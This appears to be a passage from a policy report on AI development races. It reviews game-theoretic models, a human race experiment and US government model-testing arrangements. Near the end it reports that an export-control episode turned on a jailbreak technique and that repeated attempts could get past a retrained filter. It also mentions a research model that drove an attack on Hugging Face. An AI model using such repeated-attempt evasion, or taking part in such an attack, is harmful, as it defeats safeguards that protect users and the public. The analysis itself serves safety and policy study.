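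There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or the rate at which that disaster arrives, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a firm that pauses there stays in danger until safety catches up. Each firm's profits grow at rate a as its own capability rises and shrink at rate b as its rival's rises. Because a is larger than b, both firms' profits rise when they advance together.

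Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two tied firms race until they reach the threshold, then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

If the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, the outcome depends on which of three ranges h falls in:

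- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Both cutoffs compare the hazard with the extra profit growth from racing. If both firms speed up from g to full speed, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(a − b). If only one speeds up, its profit growth rises by (1 − g)a, because its rival's progress doesn't reduce its profits any more than before.

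Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.1, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.25. The cutoffs are then 0.10 and 0.15. From the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)), or 6.67, times current profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + h) times current profit, a multiple of 5.88 at a hazard of 0.12 and 9.09 at a hazard of 0.06.

This compares each firm's payoff if both pace with its payoff if both race. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.10, the lower cutoff, below which permanent pacing breaks down. Racing stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15, which depends only on *a* and which this comparison does not show. At 0.12, both firms would prefer that both pace, but they could still race because each expects the other to. At 0.06, racing is the only equilibrium.

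Suppose two pacing firms conclude from a test that the hazard is 0.06 rather than 0.12. They had been running no risk, because they were on the threshold. Now they start racing, and the chance of disaster within ten periods is 45% if the test is right and 70% if it is wrong. If it is wrong, the firms are also worse off than if they had kept pacing. Risk rises in both cases because only the higher estimate of the hazard had kept the firms from going past the threshold.

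In this model, learning that safety research is going quickly supports restraint, although learning that it is less dangerous to get ahead of safety undermines it. Racing gains a firm less when safety is advancing nearly as fast as the firm can. If safety advanced at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.05, and the firms could sustain pacing even at a hazard of 0.06.

#### Misjudging where the threshold is

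A below-threshold result is more naturally read as information about where a model stands relative to the threshold than about how large the hazard is. On that reading, a correct pass does no harm, because tied firms below the threshold race even under the pacing strategy. The danger comes from misjudging where the threshold is.

Suppose both firms think the threshold is one unit higher than it really is, where one unit is what a racing firm adds in one period. They race past the real threshold and slow down only when they reach the imagined one. From then on they advance only as fast as safety does, so they stay one unit above the real threshold and the hazard never goes away.

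A false negative could do lasting damage even if somebody caught it fairly soon. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.12, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that tied firms should wait for safety to catch up only if they are within about 0.3 units of the real threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in 0.6 periods. Farther from the threshold, waiting means so much lost growth and continued danger that firms keep racing even under the pacing strategy.

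### When safer technology leads to riskier use

The best-known argument that reassurance can backfire is risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models it with two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A state that waits may learn enough to deploy the technology without risk, but its rival may deploy first.

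In Stafford and colleagues' model, a parameter called enmity sets how much a state minds losing. It ranges from zero, where losing does the state no harm, to one, where losing is as bad as the disaster.

Making the powerful version safer lowers the risk of each use, but it also tempts states to use that version when they would otherwise have chosen the weaker one or waited. In one chart of the model's results, enmity is low and one state starts ahead. If each use of the powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state ever uses it. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if they become tied. Below 17%, they use it at every stage.

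The table uses the numbers behind their charts to give the chance that the race ends in disaster when two states are tied and neither has yet mastered the technology.

| Risk each time a state uses the powerful version | Low enmity (0.3) | High enmity (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| Research cuts it to 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Both states believe it is 18%, but it is still 22% | 23% | 23% |

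With low enmity, a real safety improvement doubles the chance of disaster, because both states switch from the weaker version to the powerful one. The risk per use would have to fall to about 8% before the race was as safe as it was before the improvement. With high enmity, the states were already using the powerful version, so the improvement lowers the chance of disaster.

The bottom row goes beyond what Stafford and colleagues modelled, because the safety improvements in their model are real. It is the closest match to a false negative, because the states take more risk without any improvement in safety. This does a lot of harm between mild rivals but none between bitter ones, who were already taking as much risk as they would if reassured.

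Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking, or work on making the weaker version safer. By analogy, a company with reassuring test results would wait to publish them until they were strong enough to rule out the danger. Stafford and colleagues assume that states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one.

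Risk compensation can occur without a rival. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop developing a technology but never restart, while the hazard rises as the technology advances. The firms stop no later than the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit from continuing, so they go further when the hazard is lower.

In one of the paper's examples, firms stop after 3.5 periods at the latest, with a 78% chance of disaster by then. If the hazard were half as large at every level of technology, that limit would move to 5.2 periods and the chance of disaster would rise to 83%. If the firms wrongly believed it had halved, the chance would be 97%. Without competition for market share, a real halving would raise the chance from 22% to 39%. Rivalry increases the danger in this example, but even a firm without rivals would respond to a lower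 hazard by advancing the technology further.

### How much of a safety gain a race gives back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates the size of this effect for three AI labs. The labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. In the baseline, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities, take 18 months to finish and have a 75% chance of catastrophe.

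Gan then made safety research 25% more productive in the model. If the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But they raise their spending on capabilities to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, and up to 34% when the improvement in safety research is larger.

This result is much milder than the reversals in the other two models, partly because Gan's labs choose only how quickly to reach a fixed destination, whereas firms in *Racing to Ruin* can respond to a safety gain by going further. Another reason is that Gan's labs are already racing hard. If a false belief about safety led them to speed up to 61%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to less than 80%, judging by Gan's figure for labs that spend even more.

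Worse news about safety can also speed up the race. When safety research was made a quarter less productive in Gan's model, the labs raised their spending on capabilities to the 95% maximum, because each month of waiting now added less safety. The chance of catastrophe rose to 89%. Labs' speed therefore depends on whether they think waiting will help, not only on whether they are afraid or reassured.

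In the baseline, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a rule binding all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, and the race would take 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. Gan therefore expects audits that cover only safety, as in the White House accord of September 2026, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

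The precise numbers deserve little weight. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose to spend 50%. The 26–34% range follows from that scenario. Nobody has measured how much of a safety gain real labs give back.

### If the danger was never slowing anyone down

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reached the bleaker conclusion that the prospect of a catastrophe, however large the harm, does not deter competitors from deploying. Tan modelled a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. Because a competitor would suffer the same loss whether it came first or second, the loss cancels out when it decides whether to deploy now or wait.

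If Tan is right, reassuring test results are much less of a problem than they seem, because the danger was not slowing anyone down. Tan acknowledges an opposing result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to their having modelled competitors before the race began, when each could still choose to cooperate.

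The models differ mostly on whether holding back makes a competitor any safer. In Tan's model, the rival will advance anyway, so waiting protects nobody. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival that sees a firm stop may stop too. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach are some evidence against this, though the company resumed training its largest model within weeks.

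### Showing rivals how capable a model is

A published capability test reassures people, but it also shows rivals how good the model is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models what happens when states learn one another's capabilities. Each state starts with a given capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the less performance it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster is.

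Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. But if they discover they are close, a small gain in performance could decide the race, so they cut safety drastically.

The size of these effects depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If enmity is 0.9 in that case and the states' capabilities differ by 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of only 10%, which means a 90% chance of disaster when it deploys. If they differ by 0.9 or more, the leader chooses full safety. In one set of simulations, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until the decisiveness parameter passed about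 6, after which it was more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States discovered that it was close behind, prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal without offering proof. The United States overestimated that arsenal and rapidly built up its own missiles. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

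For AI companies, this means that publishing a low score could be risky even if the score is accurate. If it shows that several companies are almost level, each learns that a little less caution might put it ahead.

### A shared result compared with a private one

A test that several rivals share is not necessarily more dangerous than separate tests. Its failure can mislead all of them at once, but separate tests give more chances for at least one rival to be misled. Suppose two firms are developing the same dangerous technology, and any test they use misses the danger 30% of the time. If they share one test, it has a 30% chance of wrongly reassuring both. If they use separate tests with unrelated errors, the chance that both are wrongly reassured falls to 9%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 51%.

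Sharing is therefore worse if one worried firm can hold the other back, and better if one reassured firm is enough to start a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, one reassured firm may well be enough, because the hazard depends only on the leader, and a firm that believes the hazard is below the lower cutoff does better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. The case for sharing also gets stronger as the number of firms grows. If five firms each run a separate test, there is an 83% chance that at least one is wrongly reassured.

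More firms also tend to make the race faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting an industry's resources among more competitors shifts them from safety to speed. In Gan's baseline, labs would devote 11% of their computing to capabilities if there were two of them, 50% if there were three, and the 95% maximum if there were four.

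A shared pass could still do more harm than a private one in at least three situations.

*Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) summarises a 2002 result by the economists Morris and Shin, who found that public information can move people's decisions further from the truth if they strongly want to coordinate and already have precise private information. A company that has reliable internal tests but cares a lot about doing what its rivals do might set aside its own worrying result, because it knows that they have all seen the shared pass and will act on it.

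A shared pass can also lead to racing in the middle range of hazards, where racing and pacing are both equilibria and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. After a private pass, a firm can only guess whether its rival is reassured too, but after a shared pass it knows, and it may start racing because it expects its rival to. A shared warning could lead both firms to pace for the same reason, so this is a reason to make shared tests sensitive, and only sometimes a reason not to have them.

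Finally, uncertainty may have been keeping the firms cautious. *Relational Communication* (2019) discusses the economist Hirshleifer's 1971 idea that more public information can leave people worse off. Cooperation may be worthwhile on average across several possible situations but not in every one, so it can break down once people learn which situation they are in.

If the two pacing firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.20, racing forever is worth 7.69 in the first case and 4 in the second, an average of 5.85. Pacing is worth 6.67, so they pace. If a perfectly accurate shared test then shows that the hazard is 0.08, they stop pacing and start running a real risk of disaster. Nobody has made a mistake, and the firms expect to gain from racing, but they count only their own profits and ignore what the disaster would do to everyone else.

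### How openness can support restraint

A firm that paces relies on its rival not to speed up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh examined this by supposing that each firm's new capabilities stay hidden inside the company for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices and responds, and a longer delay makes doing so more tempting.

For the two firms in the worked example, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive.

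| Hazard the firms believe they face | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.15 or more | Any delay |
| 0.14 | 9.8 periods |
| 0.12 | 3.2 periods |
| 0.11 | 1.4 periods |
| 0.10 or less | None |

When companies keep their work secret, a small drop in perceived risk can lead them to speed up. If a test lowers the believed hazard from 0.12 to 0.11, pacing is still better for both firms. But if internal models stay hidden for two periods, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm would do better by speeding up in secret. The companies could restore the equilibrium by revealing their internal progress sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could help them do this.

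This part of the model assumes that hidden capabilities cause no danger until a firm deploys them, which looks wrong for AI. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. If internal models are dangerous too, secrecy is probably worse than it appears in the table.

Faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to notice in time if it stops. A shorter delay makes stopping more worthwhile, but it also makes it more attractive to wait and see whether the rival stops first. Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, improving detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, though this equilibrium returns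 once detection is fast enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since in their model openness can be dangerous however quickly information travels. But each state in their model decides only once and cannot respond to the other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time and can respond when a rival speeds up. Openness supports restraint when it lets rivals see how fast each is moving and react, and is more likely to backfire when it only tells them who is slightly ahead.

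What rivals learn from a shared dangerous-capability evaluation depends on when companies run it. Regular tests of internal models, with results promptly shared with rivals, would show whether anyone was speeding up. A pass published on launch day would reveal how capable the finished model was, but by then a company that had sped up would already have its lead.

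## A laboratory experiment with people in a simulated AI race

In most of the mathematical models, competitors take less risk when they believe the danger is greater. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which people raced one another for small sums of money. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% behaved almost exactly like those who faced 60%. They seemed to pay more attention to what their rival had just done than to the level of risk.

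### How the race worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each person played a company in a two-player race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore paid more in every round, whatever the other player chose.

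The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% risk. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept their small round payments.

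The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both stay safe. But a player whose rival is unsafe earns more by also choosing Unsafe (about five times as much at 60%, though only slightly more at 90%), so players have good reason to watch what their rivals do. A player who always chooses Safe is also easy to beat, because a rival who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins by half a step, with a risk of less than 7% under the 60% maximum.

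### The planned tests

In May 2024, before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to affect how often they chose Unsafe, especially under the 90% maximum. To measure that willingness before the race, they had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

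The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time on average under the 60% maximum and 56.4% under the 90% maximum. Based on the published figures, the true difference could be roughly 6 percentage points in either direction. The gamble players had picked did not significantly predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the other groups had finished, having noticed that people were not playing as their original model predicted. A revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk, and the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, about 8 points more than the others. But besides being run later, this group was 69% South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they adjusted for such differences and for the links between partners' choices, the gap was no longer significant. This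 is only weak evidence that a large drop in the stated risk makes people less careful.

### Responses to the rival's last move

The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be coincidences.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern in the results. In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by about 1.8 if the player had chosen Safe in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%, a bigger change than the 8-point difference between the risk groups. If the player had also chosen Unsafe, the odds were multiplied by about 2.7.

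The statistical model registered in advance gives a weaker result. It estimates the first figure at 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model gives each pair its own baseline, which removes coincidental similarities between partners but may also remove some of their real influence on each other. People probably did respond to their rivals, but the size of the response is uncertain.

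Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the main analysis and got almost identical numbers. This confirms the calculation but isn't an independent replication, because they used the same data and both original researchers took part. They also trained a program to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the program's predictive weight and the maximum risk for 12%. But the program predicted poorly. Given one unsafe choice and one safe one, it rated the unsafe one as more likely to be unsafe only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

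### Whether falling behind makes people reckless

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices.

The direction of the effect also depends on what the player did last, as the table shows.

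| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe per extra step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% higher |

Choosing Unsafe moves players ahead, so the leaders tend to be people who keep choosing it. Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Falling behind may push some cautious players into taking risks, but the experiment does not show that falling behind causes unsafe play in general. It also cannot show that competition causes unsafe play, because every player had a rival.

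### A model with four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members tend to imitate whoever earns more. Each member uses one of four strategies. Two of them are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. The other two open with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

When members reliably imitate the higher earners, always playing Unsafe becomes the most common strategy at 10% maximum risk. At 60%, the most common strategy is the copier that opens with Unsafe, and at 90% it is the copier that opens with Safe. According to Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, this version predicts unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, while people's actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The simulation comes close to the human figures only if its members give very little weight to earnings. Simple copying could therefore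 produce results like these, but so could many other kinds of behaviour.

### What this suggests about passing a test

If companies behave like these players, a lower estimate of the danger would do little by itself to speed up a race. Passing a test would matter mainly because it allows one company to release a model. Its rivals would respond to the release even if they didn't believe the test result or know about it. Delaying the first release might therefore do more good than correcting everyone's beliefs about the risk.

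Players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had, so responding to rivals can also support restraint. But real companies may copy speed more readily than caution, since OpenAI's rivals mostly carried on when it restricted work on Astra.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for any of this, because the maximum risk never changed during a race, so players never learned halfway through that the technology was less dangerous than they had thought. Players also knew exactly how their risk was calculated, whereas a company has to rely on a test that might be wrong.

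Another important difference from a real AI race is that the setback hit only a player who won or tied, so losing was a way to stay safe. In the simulation, the copier that opens with Safe does well at 90% partly because it stays half a step behind an unsafe rival and avoids the setback. A company that lost a real AI race would not be protected from a disaster its rival caused. That might lead it to push for joint restraint, or to decide that holding back was pointless.

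The players were also individuals with two minutes to make each decision and a few pounds at stake. A company has investors, safety staff and written policies, any of which could change how it reacts to a rival. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a more realistic exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which participants play four or more governments and technology companies. This role-playing game is useful for exploring what might happen, but it does not isolate the effect of a single change, such as a test result.

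### Experiments with reassuring news

Nobody appears to have given players in a simulated AI race a reassuring test result. The closest experiments are about health, and they give mixed support for risk compensation.

One of them, *Does receiving a SARS-CoV-2 antibody test result change COVID-19 protective behaviors?* (Ludema, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2022), tested 1,076 students for antibodies and randomly chose who would get the result at once and who would wait four weeks. A positive result could reassure students that they were already immune. Two weeks later, the groups showed no significant difference in wearing masks, keeping their distance, avoiding social events or staying at home. But everyone's result came with a reminder to stay careful, and only 47 students had a positive result, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

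The name of a test can change what people believe about the result. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, asked 1,204 British adults to imagine testing positive for coronavirus antibodies. Of those told it was an "Immunity" test, 19.1% thought they would have no risk of infection, compared with 9.8% of those told it was an "Antibody" test. The wording did not significantly change how people said they would behave. A developer that calls a model "safe" instead of "below the threshold" might similarly mislead people, without necessarily changing what they do.

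The best evidence that feeling protected encourages risk comes from a University of Bath study, *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*. Tim Gamble and Ian Walker had 80 people inflate a balloon on a screen, half wearing a bicycle helmet and half a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. The helmet group took more risks, although a helmet could not protect them from anything in the game. The study was small, and it measured a general mood more than a response to information.

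Climate experiments are more like an AI race because a disaster harms all the players. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six. If a group paid too little into a common fund, each member lost 90% of their remaining money. At first, the groups knew only that the amount needed was between $0 and $240. Contributions increased when groups learned halfway through that it was between $108 and $132, but not when they learned that it was between $84 and $156.

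Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which 80% of groups avoided disaster when they knew that the threshold was exactly 150. Only 40% avoided it when they knew that the threshold was between 145 and 155, and none did when the range was wider. An imprecise test might therefore fail to slow rivals down even if nobody is reassured by it.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same researchers told some groups midway that they would need to contribute about 150 tokens instead of 100. Those groups contributed more, though perhaps not enough. Neither experiment told groups that they needed to contribute less than they had thought, which would show how people react to good news.

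### An experiment that would test the claim

Passing a test can change what people believe, and it can also lift a restriction. *Sense and sensitivity*, an ethical analysis of mass coronavirus testing, argues that a negative result is more likely to lead to risky behaviour when it exempts people from rules that still apply to everyone else. A good experiment would measure these two effects separately.

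Researchers could start with the existing race and make a disaster cost both players everything, whoever caused it. The players would not know at first whether the technology was dangerous. They would know that the test misses 30% of real dangers. Researchers would then randomly assign pairs to four conditions:

- Players can choose Unsafe throughout and get no test result.
- Players can choose Unsafe throughout and get a test result halfway.
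- A rule forbids Unsafe until halfway, then ends without a test.
- The same rule ends halfway only if the technology passes the test.

The most important comparison is between races where the test wrongly gave a pass and equally dangerous races without a test. If unsafe play rises in the second condition, beliefs alone are enough to speed up a race. If it rises only in the fourth, and by more than in the third, people are treating the pass as permission. Researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much of any increase a pass could justify. In some pairs, only one player should see the result, so researchers can tell whether the other player reacts to the result or to the rival's move.

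Researchers would need about 135 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 8-point gap between the 10% and 60% groups, if partners acted independently. Because partners influence each other, researchers would need up to twice as many. This is affordable, and it would fit the project behind the original race, which aims to study how people respond to regulation, including safety agreements, according to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*.

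AI players would be cheaper than human ones but could give very misleading answers. When Pham and colleagues had AI models play the original race, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, while GPT-5-nano rarely chose it at any risk level. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time.

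## The record of tests shared by rival companies and countries

A developer that relies on its own test has to persuade outsiders that the test was good enough. If rivals and governments already accept the test, the developer no longer has to make that case, and anyone inside the company who still doubts a model will find it harder to delay its release. Shared acceptance of a test could therefore make passing it count for more as permission to release. There is little evidence so far that this happens, mainly because most shared arrangements have no published threshold for a model to pass. Government approval worked most clearly as permission to release in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the government had also delayed that release.

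### Three American arrangements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, an executive order called for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. In September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge about safety controls. The table gives the formal position under each of these arrangements.

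| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | What a pass means | Who can block a release | Have developers cited it at a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | No published threshold | Not defined | Nobody | Yes, in general terms |
| June executive order | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The early-access procedure does not apply | Nobody | No known case |
| September accord | No common threshold | The company's controls are working | Nobody outside the company | No known case |

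CAISI has agreements with five leading developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, which continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so refusals are less likely to hide what a model can do. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, named no threshold and described the results as a way to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements. It also did not say whether every developer faces the same tests. If the tests differ, a good result for one of the five companies would reveal little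 about how it compares with the others.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) comes closer to creating a common threshold. The director of the NSA decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the government helps choose those partners.

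This procedure does not apply to a model below the threshold, so passing the test removes a step before release. A model above the threshold can still be sold, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the government could not lawfully have required licences anyway without authority from Congress.

The threshold is classified. The White House completed the rest of the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that customers therefore won't know which tests a model took or what counted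 as passing.

Keeping a test classified prevents developers from training their models on it and attackers from using it as a guide. Secrecy may also limit any effect on the race, since a pass can embolden rivals only if they hear about it. In August the NSA's deputy director did not reveal which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But outside researchers can't look for blind spots in a classified test, and nobody outside a small group would notice if the NSA moved the threshold.

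The companies also helped shape the framework. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, and that the White House accepted their request to keep running certain product comparisons during development without interference. Rival companies share an interest in a lenient test, and although this request sounds harmless, the public cannot see what else they asked for. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download, so one could cross the threshold without being tested.

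The September accord instead has four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: the company monitors its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of the board oversees everything. A company that presented a clean audit as showing that its model lacks a dangerous ability would be misleading people, because the audit would mean only that the company's controls work.

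Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). They could therefore pick lenient evaluators. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the accord could still produce a common threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

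### Documented effects on releases

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ended public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by applying export controls to them, although no American official had formal authority to block a model. According to Techopedia, Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had retrained one of its filters and CAISI had verified that the filter blocked the technique at issue in more than 99% of attempts.

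The test that led to this release covered a safeguard against only one technique, so it gave no assurance about others. Repeated attempts could also get past the safeguard. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic had disputed the severity of the problem, noting that researchers could reproduce the same behaviour on three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

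Two weeks later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June. CAISI did further testing, and the administration then gave a "green light" for a broad launch, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

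In this case, unlike in the earlier release decisions, the company said what it would otherwise have done. Altman wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The process therefore delayed general access by 13 days, even though it ended in literal permission to release.

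Officials asked for the delay shortly after their treatment of Anthropic's models had shown what they could do to a company. As far as anyone outside knows, the delay did not result from a bad test score. The Center for American Progress, which is highly critical of the administration, calls the arrangement licensing under another name. That seems to describe June and July fairly, but it fits the written rules less well. If companies come to expect a review before every major launch, they may start to plan around it and set the date so that approval arrives on time.

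Developers have mentioned government testing when launching models, but usually as part of the process rather than as proof of safety. At the GPT-5.6 launch, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Later in July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

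In an older example, a company gained credibility from a test before the public could read the results. When Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, its announcement mentioned joint testing by the American and British institutes. The institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. Customers learned in October that two governments had tested the model, but not what they had found. This matters even if the tests were good, because the announcement would have sounded just as reassuring if they had been poor.

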